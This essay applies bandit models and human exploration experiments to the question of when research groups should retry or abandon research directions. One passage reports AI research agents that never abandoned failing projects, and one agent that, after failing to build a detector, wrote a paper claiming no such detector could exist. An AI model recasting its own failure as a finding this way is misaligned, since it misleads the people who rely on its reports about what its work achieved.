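In *Entry and exit decisions under public and private information*, Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) ran such a comparison with 83 students. The students could enter or leave a market whose payoff changed every half second. The payoff varied around 100 points, keeping on average 85% of its distance from 100 at each step, plus a new random shock. Staying out always paid 92. Forty-one students could see the market payoff at all times, and the other 42 saw it only while they were in the market.

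A hot stove effect should have kept the second group out of the market for longer, because they could not see it recover. In simulations, players who made rational forecasts also stayed out slightly more when the payoff was hidden (33% of the time) than when it was visible (31%). But the students who could not see the payoff spent less time out of the market than those who could, and their typical absence was shorter. Chernulich and colleagues conclude that these students were willing to give up some payoff for information. They averaged 100.11 points per period, compared with 101.16 for the other group and an expected 100 for someone who never left the market.

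This result shows that people will give up some payoff to check an option they have left, but it is a weak test of the hot stove effect. The experimenters had told the students how the payoff moved. After the payoff fell to 60 points, a student could work out that it would be back above 92 in about ten periods, or five seconds, so a low payoff gave no reason to think that the market was bad in general. Participants in the study by Biele and colleagues had to learn from experience whether a bad option would recover.

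People may also leave an option without forming a lasting low opinion of it. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) had 258 people draw cards from two decks whose shares of winning cards drifted. Participants saw only the card they drew. They stayed with the same deck after 93.3% of wins, switched after 39.2% of losses, and chose the better deck 76.6% of the time. The current deck's odds of winning helped predict whether people stayed, but the other deck's odds made almost no difference. Zid and colleagues conclude that people mostly compare the current option with a threshold and leave when it falls below that threshold.

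Someone who chooses this way goes back to an abandoned deck as soon as the current one disappoints, however badly the abandoned one did before. This protects against the hot stove effect only while the current option can disappoint, because a safe option that always pays more than the threshold gives the person no reason to leave. Both decks were risky, so the experiment could not show how often people return from a safe option.

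### Slow reactions to change

Even people who see every payoff can be slow to react to a change. Wright and Rakow describe a game by Rakow and Miler in which one machine gave 10 points with probability 0.7 and otherwise took away 20. The other machine had the same two outcomes, but its chance of a win fell gradually from 0.9 to 0.5, so its average payoff dropped from 7 points to −5 while the first machine's stayed at 1. Participants saw both machines' outcomes on every trial. They found the better machine quickly at the start but took longer to switch after the change.

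Some participants also saw a running total of each machine's wins and losses. This helped them at first but sometimes delayed their response to the change. A running total gives the first result as much weight as the latest, which makes sense when the odds are fixed but misleads when they drift.

In Wright and Rakow's own first experiment, with 36 participants, one machine's chance of winning dropped suddenly from 0.7 to 0.3 after trial 40, while the other's stayed at 0.5. Participants again saw both payoffs. After the change, they moved towards the machine that was now better, but they chose the better machine less reliably than before.

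Konstantinidis and colleagues (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, varied whether a risky option improved or got worse. They found that people have more trouble noticing an improvement than a decline, even when they can see forgone payoffs. A lack of feedback therefore cannot be the only reason people fail to return to an option that has recovered. People who relied more on recent experience adapted better to both kinds of change.

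## What the models imply for choosing research directions

Bandit theory grew partly out of research planning. Niño-Mora describes Thompson's question about dividing patients between two treatments as a research-planning problem. Gittins wrote his 1968 doctoral thesis on the optimal allocation of resources in chemical research and later worked on planning for the pharmaceutical industry.

A research direction is less clearly defined than a treatment. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009) compares an investigator, who decides each morning whether to refine an orthodox model or test a radical one, to a gambler choosing a lever. According to a footnote, the standard bandit problem is much simpler than the scientist's, because the scientist's levers have payoffs that change with context and new levers keep appearing. The restless bandit model includes changing payoffs but not new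 levers.

The waiting times below follow mathematically from the two-state arm. The findings on how people explore come from experiments in which students played for small sums. Applying either to a research group is an analogy, and it may fail even if the mathematics or the experiment is sound.

### When to retry a failed direction

The risky arm can represent a research direction that is either workable or blocked, and the safe option, which has a payoff of 0.4, can represent dependable routine work. The formula for the average payoff then gives the best waiting time for any rate of drift.

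| Chance of switching per period | Average length of a spell | Best waiting time | Average payoff | Best waiting time if each restart costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 periods | 1 | 0.53 | never leave |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 3 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 11 | 0.67 | 17 |

If a period is three months and q is 0.1, the direction's prospects flip every two and a half years on average, and the group should try again after nine months.

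When drift is slow, the best wait balances two losses. Suppose the chooser retries n periods after a failure. The retry succeeds with probability of about nq and a success starts a run of 1/q periods, so a cycle contains about n successes and lasts about 2n periods. Each cycle also contains one failure, which costs the forgone safe payoff s plus any restart cost c, or (s + c)/2n per period. Waiting longer reduces this loss, but the arm is then more likely to turn good and sit unused. That happens in a share nq of cycles and wastes n/2 periods on average, each worth 1 − s, for a loss of nq(1 − s)/4 per period. The total is smallest when the two losses are equal:

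n = √(2(s + c) / ((1 − s)q))

For q = 0.01 and no restart cost, this gives 11.5 periods from failure to retry, close to the exact answer of 12. Because q is under a square root, drift that is a hundred times slower makes the wait only about ten times longer. A bad spell at this q lasts 100 periods on average, but the chooser should retry after 11. The chance of success is only 11% at that point, but the retry is worthwhile because a success brings 100 good periods on average.

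Restarting a real project can mean rebuilding equipment or relearning a literature. In the model, a restart penalty of 0.5 raises the middle waiting time from 3 to 5, which is a reason to wait longer before returning to a stopped project. The same penalty can also be a reason not to stop. When the arm switches with probability 0.3, it is better never to leave, because staying through good and bad spells averages 0.50, while leaving after each failure averages at most 0.41.

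Cheap attempts have the opposite effect. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open mathematical problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about as much, the total was $1,000 to $11,000 per result. At that price it can make sense to retry a whole list of shelved problems, even if nine attempts in ten fail.

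The waiting times also assume that the chooser continues indefinitely. With q = 0.1 and a restart cost of 0.5, a retry after five periods on the safe option is worthwhile only if at least five periods remain, counting the retry itself. A group near the end of a grant should therefore explore less than one at the start. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an AI system for autonomous research that uses a similar rule. The system adjusts how strongly it favours its most promising plans according to its remaining budget, because there are few chances left to act on evidence that arrives late.

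### What to record when a direction fails

The model's recommendation depends on q, and a group can estimate q only if it knows why the direction failed. If a proof rules the approach out, the arm never switches and nobody should return. If the detector was too noisy, q depends on how fast detectors improve. A failure caused by a contaminated sample is weak evidence about the direction, so the group can repeat the work at once. Left to Solve, a website where AI agents attempt open mathematical problems, keeps a public "graveyard" of the attempts that agents have handed back, with the reasons.

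The record should also name what would have to change for the project to be worth resuming, so that the group can check on the detectors without rerunning it. In the two-state model with q = 0.1, a chooser who could see after each period whether the arm had been good, even without using it, would average 0.65 instead of 0.60. If there is no such sign, the group can only find out by trying again, and it should set a date for that when it stops.

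A bad review may not be enough to make anyone abandon a project. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents reran experiments in response to criticism but never abandoned a project and started over, although their own reviews were consistently negative and they had the tools to restart. One agent failed to build a detector, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agents had to produce a paper, which may explain that choice. Human researchers might have abandoned the project sooner.

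Mathematics in 2026 shows how quickly outside events can change a problem's prospects. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models on November 20. A mathematician who had shelved a problem years earlier now had reason to try it again and to check whether someone had already solved it. The example illustrates drift but does not test the model, because nobody compared mathematicians who followed different waiting rules.

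*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) offers some evidence from research careers. It follows scientists who published at two leading machine-learning conferences through the rise of deep learning. Those who stayed with their topics were cited less afterwards, and the declining popularity of some topics explained only about a fifth of the difference. Among matched scientists, those who stayed published about 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation impact was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study does not establish that staying caused the lower impact, and a single large shift is weak evidence about how often to change topics in calmer times.

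### Exploring new directions

A group must also decide how often to try something it has never tried. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev (2013) studied this choice with 144 unmarked keys on a screen. A key paid or cost money the first time a participant pressed it and paid nothing after that. Twenty students played two games of 100 trials without knowing the payoffs.

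In one game, a new key lost 1 shekel with probability 0.9 and won 10 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.1. The best policy was to press a new key every time, but in the last 20 trials the students did so only 31% of the time. The other game reversed the signs, so a new key usually won 1 shekel but lost 0.1 on average. The students should have stopped exploring, yet they pressed new keys in 69% of the last 20 trials.

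Random error cannot explain this pattern, because it would leave more exploration in the game where exploring has the higher average payoff. Teodorescu and Erev propose that people rely on a few past experiences. Someone who recalls four earlier tries in the first game has a 66% chance of recalling no win. A further experiment with 40 students and ten sets of payoffs gave similar results. The students explored 70% of the time when new keys were worse on average but had a 95% chance of beating the familiar payoff, and 37% of the time when new keys were better on average but had only a 5% chance. The hot stove effect was not very strong, since people underweighted rare gains and rare losses about equally.

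Research looks more like the game with rare wins. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) notes that over 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. By analogy, researchers who judge new directions by their own last few attempts will explore too little. If one attempt in ten succeeds, it takes 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success, so a department's pooled record is a better guide than one person's memory. The stakes may also be higher in research than in the experiment, because the experiment's keys paid only once, while a discovery can support years of further work.

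People can also explore too much. Ding, Feng and Rong (2022), in *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, found that people tended to do so in their bandit experiments. Teodorescu and Erev's results suggest that excessive exploration is also likely in fields where most pilot studies are encouraging and the disappointments come later.

### Learning from other groups

A group that stops working on a direction can still learn about it if others publish their results. These reports supply information about forgone payoffs, and the hot stove effect arises when that information is missing. The reports are a reliable substitute only if they include failures. Suppose ten groups try the same approach and only the one that succeeds publishes. A reader sees one success in one attempt, and an eleventh group may fail the same way without knowing that nine others already have. Published failures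 also need dates and reasons, because an old failure may be poor evidence about a direction that has since changed.

But a group that can learn from others may wait for them to go first. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, studied this with 52 students playing in pairs. In each of two periods, a player chose between a known sum and three draws from an urn, with each red ball worth $5. Nobody knew the share of red balls, which stayed the same for both periods. Each player saw the partner's draws before choosing again.

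The urn was worth $7.50 on average at the start, so trying it cost players with a safe $8 option 50 cents. If nobody else tried it, the information was worth $1.25 in the second period, because it might show that the urn was better than $8. If the partner also tried it, the player's own three draws added only about 14 cents. An $8 player should therefore try the urn when the partner has a safe $12 and will stay away, and wait when the partner has a safe $4 and will try it anyway.

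The players reacted in the predicted direction, but weakly. They tried the urn 47% of the time when the predicted rate was 100%, and 22% of the time when it was 0%. Boyce and colleagues conclude that people undervalue information but still take account of who else will provide it. Controlling for the results of the draws, players were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the urn in the second period if they had chosen it in the first.

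The two-state arm allows a similar calculation with drift. Suppose q is 0.1 and each restart subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. A group that follows the best schedule and publishes every result immediately averages 0.54. A second group that stays on the safe option until it reads of a success, and then joins in, averages 0.57. If both groups wait for the other to go first, neither learns anything and each gets 0.40. Funding the first retry, or dividing the shelved directions among the groups, would remove the advantage of waiting.

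This conflict does not arise in every shared problem. In *Learning from the Experiments of Others*, Grosse and Kirchkamp (2009) gave 94 students a choice between two risky arms, one paying with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, without telling them which was which. A trial of either arm was equally informative, so nobody had to give up payoff to learn, and each player's best choice was also best for the pair. Pairs who saw each other's results averaged 1.747 points each over three rounds. Single players who made both choices averaged 1.712 points per choice, which was not significantly different. In later rounds, both choices were wrong about 1% of the time for pairs and 3.4% of the time for single players. This is modest evidence for letting group members decide separately and share results, at least when no one has to give up payoff by going first.

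Open results can also attract too many people. In September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush of AI-powered effort (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers may then stop sharing promising directions, which Tao expects would do serious long-term damage to the field.

### How far the analogy holds

Whittle's model assumes that arms change independently, but research directions often depend on the same instruments or on the difficulty of the same problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher whose lack of success with one approach also makes the others look less promising. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach works with probability 0.5 if it is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. Before any attempt, an approach has a 30% chance of working. The chance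 falls to 24% after one other approach has failed, and to 16% after three have. A group therefore has reason to expect less of neighbouring directions when one fails, and to recheck them when one revives. It can start with whichever is cheapest to test. *PrimeScientist* pools evidence across related plans in this way, whereas the Whittle index is calculated for each arm separately.

Payoffs in research also come late. If q is 0.1 and news of a failure takes three periods to arrive, the belief that the arm is good has risen to 0.30 by then, the level at which a chooser who gets news promptly would return to the arm. Delay therefore makes a failure a weaker reason to leave, and it makes each trial less useful as a guide to the present. In a field that changes quickly, early signs of progress are worth extra effort to get.

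A group should be more patient at the start of a direction whose results are hard to score. In the earlier example of an arm that pays in only half of its good periods, the belief fell below one half only after three failures in a row. A fair retry of such a direction also takes several periods. This has much the same effect as a restart cost, so the group should leave later and wait longer before returning.

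Niño-Mora recounts how mathematicians extended the Gittins index to cover new arms that arrive at random. The extension still assumes that arms don't change while unused, so it doesn't apply when old directions drift. In the two-state model, a steady supply of good new directions acts like a higher safe payoff, so the group should wait longer before returning to old ones, or never return if the new ones are good enough.

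The two-state arm switches at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, but working on a research direction can change it. The work may build skills that fade once the group leaves, which gives the group more reason to persist and less reason to return, as in Fryer and Harms's model of the student. Work can also exhaust a direction. Tao describes good open problems as a resource that mathematicians are now using up faster than it renews. A success in such a field is worth less to the next group because others will soon exhaust the problems it opens up, and leaving the field alone does not restore it.

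Nobody knows the drift rate of a research direction either, but a rough guess may be enough. A chooser who always waits three periods averages 0.50, 0.60 and 0.64 in the table's three cases, compared with the best possible 0.53, 0.60 and 0.67. Never retrying yields 0.40 in all three. A wrong guess lowers the average more when there is a restart cost. If that cost is 0.5 and q is 0.01, waiting three periods instead of 17 lowers the average from 0.65 to 0.58.

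A group can also estimate the rate by rechecking directions it has abandoned. If two out of ten failed directions have become workable after two periods, the estimate of q is a little over 0.1. Ten cases give only a rough figure, and the group should choose them at random, because rechecking only the most hopeful would make the drift look faster than it is.
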